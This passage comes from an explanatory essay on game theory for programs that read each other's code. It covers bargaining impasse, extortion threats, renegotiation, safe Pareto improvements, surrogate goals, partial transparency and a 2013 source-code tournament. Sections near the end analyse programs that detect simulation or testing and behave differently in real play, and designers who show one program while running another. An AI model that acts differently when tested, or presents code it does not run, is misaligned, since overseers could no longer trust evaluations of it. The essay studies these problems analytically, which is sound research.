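DiGiovanni and his co-authors call such an outcome a *subjective equilibrium*. Each designer has chosen the best program given her beliefs about the other side, but those beliefs may be wrong, unlike in a Nash equilibrium. The folk theorem covers only Nash equilibria, so it can't be used to predict how often designers will fail to reach one.

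The same problem arises if agents can read each other only after a delay. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. Schelling's two letter writers had the same problem when their binding letters crossed in the post.

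### Impasse between ordinary bargainers

Economists have found similar failures in models where nobody can read anyone's code. In a model Vincent Crawford published in 1982, two bargainers announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Binmore and his co-authors report that impasse can occur in this model, and that raising the loss from backing down doesn't necessarily make impasse rarer.

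In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each bargainer can accept a small loss to try to commit to a demand, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1 and the bargainers repeatedly rule out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, only one outcome remains, and it ends in conflict with probability *q*². Negotiations therefore fail 25% of the time when half of attempts succeed, and 81% of the time when 90% of attempts succeed.

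Roughly, each side tries to commit because holding back hardly helps. A bargainer who commits gets nearly everything if the other side's attempt fails, and if it succeeds, he gets next to nothing whether or not he committed. When attempts never fail, three outcomes remain possible: one side gets everything, the other side does, or conflict is very likely.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's model suggests that programs could do worse than people, because code that nobody can change is a commitment that never fails. However, their bargainers commit to fixed demands, whereas a program can make its demand depend on the other program's code. Other models have more optimistic results. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that bargainers are penalized for conceding and finds that those who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although other equilibria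 involve delay.

People also commit less aggressively than the theory predicts. In an experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12. One person proposed a split, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit beforehand, she should in theory have demanded €10, which would leave the proposer no better off than disagreement. But responders committed to about half of the money. When both people could commit at the same time, they tended to commit to an even split. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions lost almost no money, while pairs who couldn't commit were still losing money through rejected offers.

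Both sides can easily think of an even split of €12. But if two designers have contributed different amounts, or are dividing something harder to measure than money, each may commit to a split that they consider fair and the other considers greedy.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

A program can accept unfair demands some of the time, rather than always accepting or always refusing them. In a reply to Kokotajlo about commitment races, Yudkowsky gave the example of splitting $10. If he thought $5 was fair and someone demanded $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander would then expect slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5.

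Suppose Bob's program accepts a demand with a probability just below the fair share divided by the demand. The table omits the "just below" and uses the exact ratio.

| Alice demands | Bob accepts | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | Always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$6** | 5 times in 6 | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| **$8** | 5 times in 8 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| **$9** | 5 times in 9 | $5.00 | $0.56 |

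The rule gives Alice's designer no reason to demand more than $5. If she submits a program that insists on $6 anyway, Bob still gets $3.33 on average. He would get $4 if he always gave in and nothing if he always refused.

The rule also works against extortion. Alice's demand for $1,000 is profitable only if Bob pays more than a third of the time, so his program can make it unprofitable by paying slightly less often than that. Against someone who threatens him regardless of his policy, Bob loses about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

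All this assumes that Alice can't predict Bob's random choice. If her program could predict it, it would demand $6 when he was about to accept and $5 otherwise, for an average of $5.83. It would also threaten him only when he was about to pay. Bob therefore has to show her the odds but hide the outcome, so his program needs random numbers that hers can't reproduce.

### What counts as fair?

Alice may sincerely believe that she deserves $6, perhaps because she did more of the work. If Bob thinks $5 is fair and follows the rule, one deal in six fails, which wastes $1.67 on average. If Bob instead believes that he deserves $6, he regards $4 as Alice's fair share and accepts her demand only two times in three, which wastes a third of the money on average.

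Small disagreements cause few deals to fail. If Alice thinks she deserves $5.10 and Bob thinks $5 is fair, about 2% of deals fail, whereas two programs that refused to accept less than those amounts would lose the whole $10 every time. But when the parties bargain over many things at once, their ideas of a fair deal may be far apart, and most deals could fail. Bob could reduce the failures by moving his idea of fairness towards Alice's after each one, but that would give her a reason to overstate what she thinks she deserves.

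The rule also depends on how Bob's program calculates the fair share. If it used Nash's solution, it would treat $4,750 as the fair payment once Alice had committed to pressing the button, so under the rule it would pay that amount every time. To resist extortion, the program needs a definition of fairness that threats don't affect.

The ROSE value, which the LessWrong contributor Diffractor proposed in 2022, aims at a division that threats can't move. In Alice and Bob's case, that has to be the division they would reach if Alice's button didn't exist, so Bob pays nothing. A program that uses such a standard still clashes with one that uses Nash's. If Alice's program demands $4,750 and Bob's treats any payment as unfair, his program can make her threat unprofitable on average, but it can't stop her from pressing the button if her code already commits her to it.

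### Programs that renegotiate

Another approach is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and limit the damage. In the proposal by DiGiovanni and his co-authors, each designer starts with the program they would otherwise have submitted, called the *default*, and adds a routine for renegotiating if the defaults produce a wasteful outcome.

1. Check whether the other program also has a renegotiation routine. If it doesn't, play the default.
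2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. Look up the outcome that each routine proposes instead. A routine may only propose outcomes that leave both sides at least as well off as the defaults would.
4. If both routines propose the same outcome, play it. Otherwise, play the default.

In the scheduling example, both programs could contain a routine that chooses slot 3 whenever their demands clash. Player 1 would still demand slot 1 and player 2 slot 2, but they would meet in slot 3 and each get a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

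DiGiovanni et al. assume each designer is certain that, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default alone. This rules out the possibility, in her eyes, that her willingness to renegotiate will encourage the other side to bargain harder. Adding the renegotiation routine then can't hurt her, because she does at least as well as before if the programs renegotiate and the same as before if they don't. She therefore always has a renegotiating program that she likes at least as much as any other.

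The designers can still fail to coordinate, because player 1's routine might replace a clash with slot 1 while player 2's replaces it with slot 2. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and his co-authors let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The designers have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, since each can adjust her set to suit whichever rule they adopt.

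A program can also choose its set based on how the other program chooses its own. Otherwise, adding a modest fallback could hurt Player 1, because the rule may pick it when a generous opponent would have given her a better deal. She can avoid this by offering the fallback only to opponents who would otherwise leave her with less.

### What renegotiation guarantees

Under the main theorem's assumptions, designers always have reason to choose programs that give each side at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these is slot 2 for player 1 and slot 1 for player 2. Each player's worst outcome gives them 1, so these programs guarantee each player at least 1.

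Suppose the programs would otherwise find no outcome in common and get nothing. Player 1 can add to her set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and gives her between 1 and 3. None of these gives player 2 more than his guaranteed minimum, so he has no reason to bargain harder in the hope of getting one. Player 2 can likewise add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and gives him between 1 and 3. Both additions include the outcome where each player gets 1, so the programs can now agree on it.

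This argument needs stronger assumptions about beliefs. Programs that never renegotiate must again treat a renegotiating program as they would treat its default. Each designer must also be certain that, if she adds these outcomes to her set, the other program's set will stay the same or grow only by some of the same outcomes. The shared rule must never leave anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the outcome the rule would have picked without them.

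The value of the guarantee depends on the game. When Alice and Bob divide $10, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is $0. Two programs that each insist on $6 already get $0, so the theorem guarantees them nothing more. If their disagreement also led to a fight that cost each of them $3, the guarantee would save each of them $3.

Suppose the rules fix the demand in Alice's threat at $1,000. The efficient outcomes are then peace, payment, and lotteries between peace and payment. If she threatens and Bob refuses, renegotiation guarantees that she loses nothing and he loses at most $1,000. If she can instead demand all $10,000 he has, handing it all over is one of the efficient outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't protect him.

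DiGiovanni and his co-authors also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this in bargaining problems, even over many rounds that must each improve the outcome for both sides. Suppose each designer expects the other side to concede a little more each round and almost everything by the last. Each designer's best plan is then to make tiny concessions and wait, so each round brings only a small improvement and they finish barely above the minimum. In the scheduling example, each expects nearly 3 and gets hardly more than 1, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each on average. These beliefs satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

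The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three authors worked, lists several doubts about the result in a later research agenda. The theorem assumes that the agents commit independently, but an agent that can announce its commitment first might influence what the others do. The assumptions about beliefs may fail if agents base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether the other renegotiates at all. Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. The Center also says the current version of the program needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

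### Replacing a war with a simulated one

Renegotiation is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without the change. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022 for people who have delegates play a game on their behalf and can't say how likely the delegates are to play it in any given way. They don't need to predict this, because the change can't make any of them worse off.

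The Effective Altruism Foundation describes a version for two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each of them, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. If they fight, the first country gets 40 on average and the second gets 20. If they both trust a simulator that reproduces the odds of a real war, they can instead run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. They then get 60 and 40 on average, because neither loses the 20 from fighting.

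The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests using such a simulation only if bargaining fails. Each side makes the same demands as before, so neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair division, and neither becomes easier to exploit. The Center mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent, but notes important differences.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

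*Surrogate goals*, which the Foundation credits to Baumann, apply the same principle to threats. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new than about what the agent values. The hope is that threateners will then target the new goal, and that the successor will give in exactly as often as the agent would have.

Suppose Bob keeps a worthless file on his computer, and his designer writes a program that treats losing the file as slightly worse than losing $10,000. Deleting the file would cost Alice $500, the same as pressing the button. Because the program treats losing the file as worse, Alice threatens the file instead of the money. If Bob's program would have paid her 60% of the time when she threatened the money, it also pays 60% of the time when she threatens the file.

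| | Alice threatens the money | Alice threatens the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | 1,000, −1,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |
| **Bob refuses and Alice executes** | −500, −10,000 | −500, 0 |
| **Average if Bob pays 60% of the time** | 400, −4,600 | 400, −600 |

Bob saves $4,000 on average, and Alice earns as much as before, since otherwise she wouldn't go along with the change. Once she is threatening the file, Bob would like his program to refuse every time, because he doesn't mind losing it. But if Alice read this in the code, she would threaten the money again. The surrogate goal protects Bob only if his program responds to threats against the file as it would to threats against the money, and Alice can see that it does.

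A safe Pareto improvement can't end extortion, because a change that took away Alice's $1,000 would make her worse off and so wouldn't be an improvement for every party. It can reduce the harm when a threat fails, which is valuable if threats often fail but almost worthless if Bob always pays.

A careless choice of surrogate could even attract threats. If Bob's program pays only 20% of the time, threatening the money loses Alice $200 on average, so she doesn't do it. If deleting the file cost her only $100, threatening to delete it would earn her $120 on average, and Bob would go from losing nothing to losing $200 on average. Switching to the surrogate is safe for Bob if it doesn't change whether Alice threatens him, but here it does, because carrying out the threat costs her less.

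### Will cheaper conflict make agents demand more?

Bob's side might change its behaviour too, making higher demands if it expects a failed negotiation to end in a simulation, much as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. If the other side foresees this, it may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure the other side.

- *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side has agreed to the improvement. The other side's bargaining position is then no worse than if it had refused to take part.
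- *Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and still fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% from every opponent, even those that don't take part, only because it expects most of them to take part. If it had known that a particular opponent wouldn't take part, it would have demanded 50%. Its higher demand makes a real conflict with that opponent more likely. The Center says it is still unclear whether agents need to meet the second condition.

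The order of decisions may matter for surrogate goals. If Bob's designer decides when the program should refuse before giving it the surrogate goal, he can choose a tough policy, knowing that threats will soon be aimed at a worthless file. If he gives the program its new goal first and lets it choose the bargaining policy, the program has something to lose and so has less reason to be reckless. The Center warns that early decisions could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, if a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, the system cannot adopt a surrogate goal when no human can be reached.

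### Promises that can be checked only afterwards

Alice has to read Bob's code to know that his program really cares about the file. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that require less verification. Players make promises that nobody can verify in advance, but anyone watching the game can see whether a player has broken one.

The simplest such promise is to disarm, meaning not to use certain actions. Players can also promise to let the result of a "token game" decide what they do in the real game. In the token game, they only announce moves, which have no effect of their own. A simulated war has much the same structure. In a third arrangement, players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and they promise to act on that information. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also examine how hard it is to compute whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement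 of each type. They find efficient methods for some versions of this problem and show that others are computationally hard.

The players need some other reason, like a penalty or a reputation worth protecting, to keep these promises. If a country loses the simulated war and invades anyway, everyone can see it has broken its promise, but by then the real war has started.

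## What if the code is only partly visible, or is not the code that runs?

Alice's program makes her threat credible only if Bob reads it correctly and she runs it. Bob's refusal policy likewise depends on Alice reading his program correctly and on Bob running it. Either condition can fail, and a failure doesn't always hurt both sides equally.

### When the reader makes mistakes

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a commitment like Alice's can lose all its value even if Bob misreads her code only one time in a hundred. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a similar game. One firm, the leader, chooses how much to produce, and another, the follower, gets a report of that choice before making its own. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

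| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces a normal amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

For any fixed output by the follower, the leader does better by producing a normal amount. But if the report is always correct, the follower produces little when the leader produces a lot and a normal amount otherwise. The leader therefore gets 4.80 by producing a lot and 3.20 by producing a normal amount.

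Now suppose the report is wrong 1% of the time, and the follower is sure the leader will produce a lot. The follower will take any report of normal output for a mistake and produce little anyway. The leader can then switch to a normal amount and get 6.40, so it can't be certain to produce a lot in equilibrium. If the follower is instead sure of normal output, it ignores any report of high output, and the leader has no reason to produce a lot. However rare the mistakes are, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one the firms would reach if the follower saw nothing.

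Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that the result depends on leaving out randomised strategies. With 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of normal output is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, and the follower does equally well with either response. It produces little about 49% of the time after such a report, and always after a report of high output. These responses are just enough to keep the leader from producing a normal amount more often. The leader gets about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect reports, and the difference disappears as the noise shrinks.

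*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with more players. Unless some payoffs happen to be equal, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise has an equilibrium of the noisy game close to it when the noise is small.

The game still has equilibria in which the leader gains little or nothing from moving first, so theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection method that favours the leader. Schlag and Oechssler, in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examined many ways players might learn or evolve. Almost all could end in the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage, and some always did.

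Huck and Müller's experiment favours van Damme and Hurkens. In each version of the game, 20 pairs played five rounds, with new partners each round. When 1% of reports were wrong, 13 of the 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. With perfect reports it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller put down partly to boredom.

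### What noise does to a threat

Alice's threat differs from the leader's commitment because she doesn't have to carry it out if it works. Suppose that only Bob can read the other's code, that he misreads it 1% of the time, and that he is certain Alice's program will press the button if he refuses. He pays no matter what his reading shows. A bluff would earn Alice's designer the same $1,000, so she has no reason to replace the program with one, and extortion is still an equilibrium.

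Peace is also an equilibrium when Bob's reading of the code is noisy, just as it is when reading costs him a little. If he is certain that Alice is bluffing, he treats any sign of a real threat as a misreading and refuses to pay. A real threat would then cost Alice $500, so her designer submits a bluff or no threat at all. But Bob must be almost certain from the start that she is bluffing, because otherwise a reading that shows a real threat should persuade him to pay.

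Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found that noise in observing a commitment can make a threat completely ineffective. In their model, a monopolist faces a possible competitor in each of its markets, one after another. It loses 1 if it fights a competitor, gets 0 if it shares the market, and earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out. With a small probability, the monopolist can bind itself in advance to a plan for which markets it will fight in. Otherwise it decides as it goes along. Competitors see its plan with a small chance of error, and at first they think a binding plan is too unlikely to deter them from entering.

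The threat unravels from the last market in which the plan calls for a fight.

1. In equilibrium, competitors already know which plan a monopolist that can bind itself would choose, so they take a report of any other plan for an error.
2. A monopolist that can't bind itself announces the same plan, because announcing it costs nothing. The report therefore doesn't reveal which kind of monopolist they face.
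3. A monopolist that is free to choose won't fight in that last market, since no later competitor would stay out because of it. Until then it has acted exactly as the plan requires, so the competitor has learned nothing and enters.
4. Fighting there only loses money, so a monopolist that can bind itself leaves it out of the plan. The previous fight is now the last one, and the same argument removes it.

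In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. The monopolist's plan would keep competitors out if they could see it perfectly and the monopolist were really bound by it. But the model doesn't let the monopolist commit to fighting at random, and Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that allowing this might preserve the value of commitment, as it does in Bagwell's game.

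### Seeing part of a program

A reader may also learn something true about a program without learning exactly which program it is. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players *translucent* if each believes that changing her strategy might lead the other to change his. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is considering defecting, and the other player will notice with probability *a* and defect too. Cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 3(1 − *a*) on average, so she should cooperate if *a* is above one third.

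In their model, common belief in rationality rules out a strategy only when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. This is a weak test for threats. Refusing might cost Bob nothing or $10,000, and paying costs him $1,000, so the test rules out neither choice.

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied programs whose only information about each other is a number measuring how different they are. This can be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two identical programs each cooperate only if the number is zero. If the number is nonzero for every program that would defect, a designer who switches to one gets 0 instead of 2, because the other program defects too. But the number has to reflect any change that turns cooperation into defection. If it is computed by comparing the two texts and rounding the result, a designer might replace "cooperate"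 with "defect" in one line without changing the number.

Knowing only a program's general type can be enough to enforce almost any agreement. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, Wärneryd (2014) considers players who see only which class the other's rule belongs to, where there are fewer classes than rules. He shows that for any finite two-player game, some arrangement of this kind has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible pair that gives each player at least their security level. These include outcomes in which Bob pays Alice, so she doesn't need his full code to extort $1,000 if she can tell programs that pay from programs that don't.

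### Changing behaviour without being noticed

Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which partial transparency achieves nothing. In their model, a program receives a list giving the probability that the other designer submitted each possible program. The list depends on the program that designer submitted, but several programs may produce the same list.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that takes whatever action she wants but produces the same list for the other side. Such a replacement must exist for every program she might submit, every list her own program might receive and every action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the ordinary game's Nash equilibria without randomisation.

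To prove this, suppose that a player's action in a program equilibrium isn't her best reply to the other's action. She can submit a lookalike that plays the best reply instead. The other program receives the same list as before, so it acts as before, and she gains. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Conversely, the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation remain program equilibria, as they do when code is fully readable.

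If only one player can deviate undetectably, then by the same argument her action must be a best reply, but the other player's need not be. This matters for extortion because Alice and Bob need to hide different things.

In one version of their game, Alice's program decides whether to press the button and Bob's program decides how much to pay, neither seeing the other's action first. If Bob has undetectable deviations, he never pays in such an equilibrium, because his designer can always submit a program that looks like it will pay but pays nothing. If only Alice has undetectable deviations, the theorem implies that she doesn't press the button in equilibrium. Bob may still be paying, though, because she also doesn't press it when extortion succeeds.

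Hidden code protects Bob less if Alice can wait to see whether the money arrives, because he can't disguise a failure to pay. Extortion is a Nash equilibrium of that game even when neither side can read any of the other's code, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Testing a program can leave the same gap as reading only part of its code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if one side sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's designer can make it behave differently on all other inputs. The tests can then deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

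### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues compute how much cooperation is possible under partial transparency. They use the same eight programs as in their experiment with full transparency. Four of these run their opponent against simple programs to see how it behaves. One of the four copies whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.

Each program receives a list of probabilities for its eight possible opponents, with the highest probabilities on those that most resemble the real one. Duclaux and colleagues measure resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently. The textual measure is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to their size.

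The *transparency level* is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. It ranges from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it learns exactly which one. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 0.48 gives about as much information as one and a half answers.

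From what it has learned, a program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with. It adds up their probabilities and cooperates if the total is at least as high as its *caution* parameter. DUPOC loses its guarantee against exploitation here, because its real opponent might not be one of those it would cooperate with.

Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency level in steps of 0.01 and looked for equilibria in which everyone cooperates. The table gives the lowest level at which they found one.

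| Caution | Behavioural measure | Textual measure |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at a level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and it remains at every higher level. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations, every population at or above this threshold reached full cooperation. Most populations below it ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling, and both agents cooperated in about a fifth of meetings.

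The threshold is sharp partly because of the rule the programs follow. The probabilities change gradually as transparency rises, but a program switches from defection to cooperation as soon as their total reaches its caution. A caution of 1 requires full transparency. At any lower level, every program on the list keeps some probability, including DefectBot, so a program that won't cooperate with DefectBot can never reach a total of 1.

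Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The single threshold depends on an assumption about the unsolved question of failed proof searches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but when caution is high it also occurs in separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether, in general, more transparency always allows at least as many outcomes.

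### How sure must each side be?

The experiment covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players want to be recognised as cooperators. In a threat game, the two sides want to create different beliefs in each other, and one belief may be easier to create than the other.

Suppose Alice demands *D* dollars and her program will carry out the threat if Bob refuses. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that the threat is real is above *D*/10,000. Alice should not threaten him if she thinks the chance that he will refuse is above *D*/(*D* + 500).

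| Alice demands | Bob pays if he is at least this sure of the threat | Alice gives up if she is at least this sure of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **$500** | 5% | 50% |
| **$1,000** | 10% | 67% |
| **$5,000** | 50% | 91% |
| **$9,500** | 95% | 95% |

For any demand below $9,500, Bob's refusal has to be more convincing than Alice's threat. If each can get only a vague impression of the other's code, Alice has the advantage, because she can lower her demand until a vague impression is enough to make Bob pay. She has this advantage because the harm to Bob is large compared with what it costs her. If pressing the button cost her $5,000 instead of $500, she would give up a demand for $1,000 once she thought Bob was more than 17% likely to refuse.

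### Code that isn't the code that runs

Either side might show one program and run another. Alice could show a program that carries out her threat but run one that doesn't, and Bob could show a program that refuses to pay but run one that pays.

If Alice demands $1,000, her threat works unless Bob thinks there is at least a 90% chance that her code is fake. Bob's refusal policy stops protecting him once Alice thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that his code is fake. Moderate doubts on both sides therefore hurt Bob more than Alice.

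Complete distrust has the opposite effect. If Alice can fake her code freely and Bob knows she cares only about money, he can refuse without committing himself in advance, as he could when neither could read the other's code.

A designer may also show the real code and change it later, or step in before the code acts. It matters a great deal who can do this. The table assumes that stepping in is free, that it can always be done in time, and that both sides know who can do it.

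| Who can override their own program | After Bob's program refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Alice's program does what its code says | Peace and extortion are both equilibria |
| **Only Alice's designer** | She stops the program before it presses the button | Bob keeps his money |
| **Only Bob's designer** | He overrides the refusal and pays | Alice gets her money |
| **Both** | Alice's designer would stop her program, so Bob's has no reason to pay | Bob keeps his money |

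If both designers can step in, Alice's designer has the last move, so Alice's threat fails even though Bob's refusal policy isn't binding either. Alice's designer can keep the threat credible only by making it likely enough that she won't stop it in time. For a demand of $1,000, a 10% chance that she fails to stop it would be enough.

Companies have the same difficulty binding themselves. Adolph and Wolfstetter suggest that a monopolist might hire managers whose contracts reward them for fighting competitors. But they note that the parties can typically renegotiate such contracts, and a competitor who expects this has less reason to stay out.

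### Programs that notice a test

Simulation can also mislead if the simulated program can detect that it is being simulated. Bob's program could refuse to pay in Alice's simulation but pay if a real threat arrives. Alice's selective program would then leave him alone, and an unconditional threat would cost him $1,000 instead of $10,000. Alice's program could likewise press the button in Bob's simulations but back down in reality.

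Kovařík and colleagues assume that programs do not behave differently when they are being simulated. Without that assumption, the other program's designer can choose what a simulation shows. Reading the code may expose the deception, because the code must contain some instruction that treats tests differently. But a program that relies on simulation because its opponent's code is too complicated to understand cannot make that check.

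When simulations become useless, the two sides can still test each other in the real game, but Bob risks far more than Alice. She can threaten him to see whether he refuses, and loses $500 if he does. Bob can test whether her threat is real by refusing, but he loses $10,000 if it is.

### What trusted hardware can establish

Some computer chips can provide evidence of which program they are running. When the program loads, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The other agent compares this fingerprint with that of the code it has read. It can also send the chip a new random number to include in the signed data, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

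A match shows that a chip with a genuine key loaded that exact program. This rules out the simplest fakes if nobody has extracted the key. It doesn't show what happens outside the chip. Alice's chip may run the right program while the wire to the button is cut, and Bob may have a second account he can pay from.

The owner can usually switch the chip off as well. This weakens threats more than refusal policies, because a chip that is off can't press Alice's button but also can't pay, so Bob's refusal still holds. Alice can solve this by using a button that triggers automatically unless her chip keeps sending a signal. The threat then depends on Bob knowing that the button works this way and that she can't disconnect it.

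### What a proof can establish

Cryptographic proofs of computation don't require trust in a chip's manufacturer. A designer first publishes a short string, computed from her program, that ties her to the program without revealing it. She can later prove that a given output came from running that program on a given input. Others can check the proof without seeing the code, though generating the proof usually takes far more computation than running the program.

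Bob could use this to show that his program refuses a demand for $1,000 without revealing whether it would pay $200, whereas readable code would reveal both. But a proof about one input doesn't show how the program responds to others. To show that it refuses every threat, Bob needs a proof about the whole program, like those that DUPOC searches for.

Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote such a proof. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines behind the theorems of Duclaux and colleagues, and the Lean proof checker verified every step. Readers still have to check that the definitions describe the right programs. Even a perfect proof is only about the source code, and can't show that this code controls a bank account or a button.

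A cryptographic proof cannot make anyone run a program. Suppose Alice threatens Bob with a program that will punish him if he refuses to pay. If he refuses, she can choose not to run it, and Bob will learn from the missing proof only that she backed down. Bob can use proofs more effectively. He could publish a program that never approves payments under threat, then put his money in an account that releases it only on proof that this program approved the payment. If he didn't run the program, the money would stay in the account.

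### A neutral arena

Alice and Bob could also give both programs to a third party, who lets each program read the other, runs both and carries out their actions. If the third party is honest, the code that each side reads is the code that runs, and neither designer can replace their program after seeing the other's. If the third party also conceals whether a run is a test or the real game, the programs can't distinguish the two. A smart contract, run by many computers, can take over part of this role.

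The operator can enforce only what it controls. If it holds Bob's money but not Alice's button, his refusal is binding, but she can still back down. If it holds the button but not the money, her threat is binding, but Bob can pay from his own pocket even if his program refuses. If it holds both, threats and refusals are equally binding, and the folk theorem again allows both peace and extortion.

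Both sides must also believe that the operator won't take a bribe. Once Bob's program has refused and Alice's is about to press the button, Bob would pay the operator up to $10,000 to prevent this, and Alice would pay up to $500. If Bob expects the operator to accept, all he has to fear from the threat is the cost of the bribe.

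## What has been observed where programs already read each other?

Programs have read each other's code in an online tournament, in experiments with language models and on public blockchains. The tournament and the experiments provide evidence about cooperation but almost none about threats. The research on blockchains addresses threats, but it consists mostly of theorems.

### A tournament in 2013

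In 2013, a member of LessWrong organised a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read their opponents' source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, called for entries in Scheme, a language where one program can easily run another's code. Its sample entry cooperated only if the opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates.

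*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points. Luck clearly affected the scores, since three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner dropped to third place.

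The program with the best average cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against all other programs. Before defecting, it waited nine seconds, so that an opponent that tried to run it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 points instead of 1. Its author expected only one point from such opponents anyway and thought he might as well lower their scores. The delay harmed opponents without lowering the program's own score, but it wasn't a threat, because no demand was attached to it. The program would also have passed the test in the sample entry, since it cooperated with programs that always cooperate.

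The program that came second on average was meant to check that its opponent was simulating it properly, then copy what the opponent did in simulation. Its author had expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them. In the original tournament it never cooperated, so it behaved exactly like DefectBot.

Some programs certainly punished the wrong opponent, though nobody in the discussion counted how often. One entrant found that most of his program's mutual defections, apart from random ones, were with programs that reacted to odd features of the source text or had confused tests. Other programs failed to punish at all. A commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with the runner-up and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. One of these programs searched its opponent's code for certain words. It cooperated with the runner-up because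 the runner-up's code contained the word "quine", and it would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contained none of the words.

These results are weak evidence about what good designers would do. Several commenters thought the task was too hard for the time people spent on it, and one expected the random programs to do badly in a second tournament because other programs could easily recognise them and defect. The prize also went to the highest score, which gave entrants a reason to take points from rivals, whereas the designers in a program game care only about their own payoffs.

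### Programs written by language models

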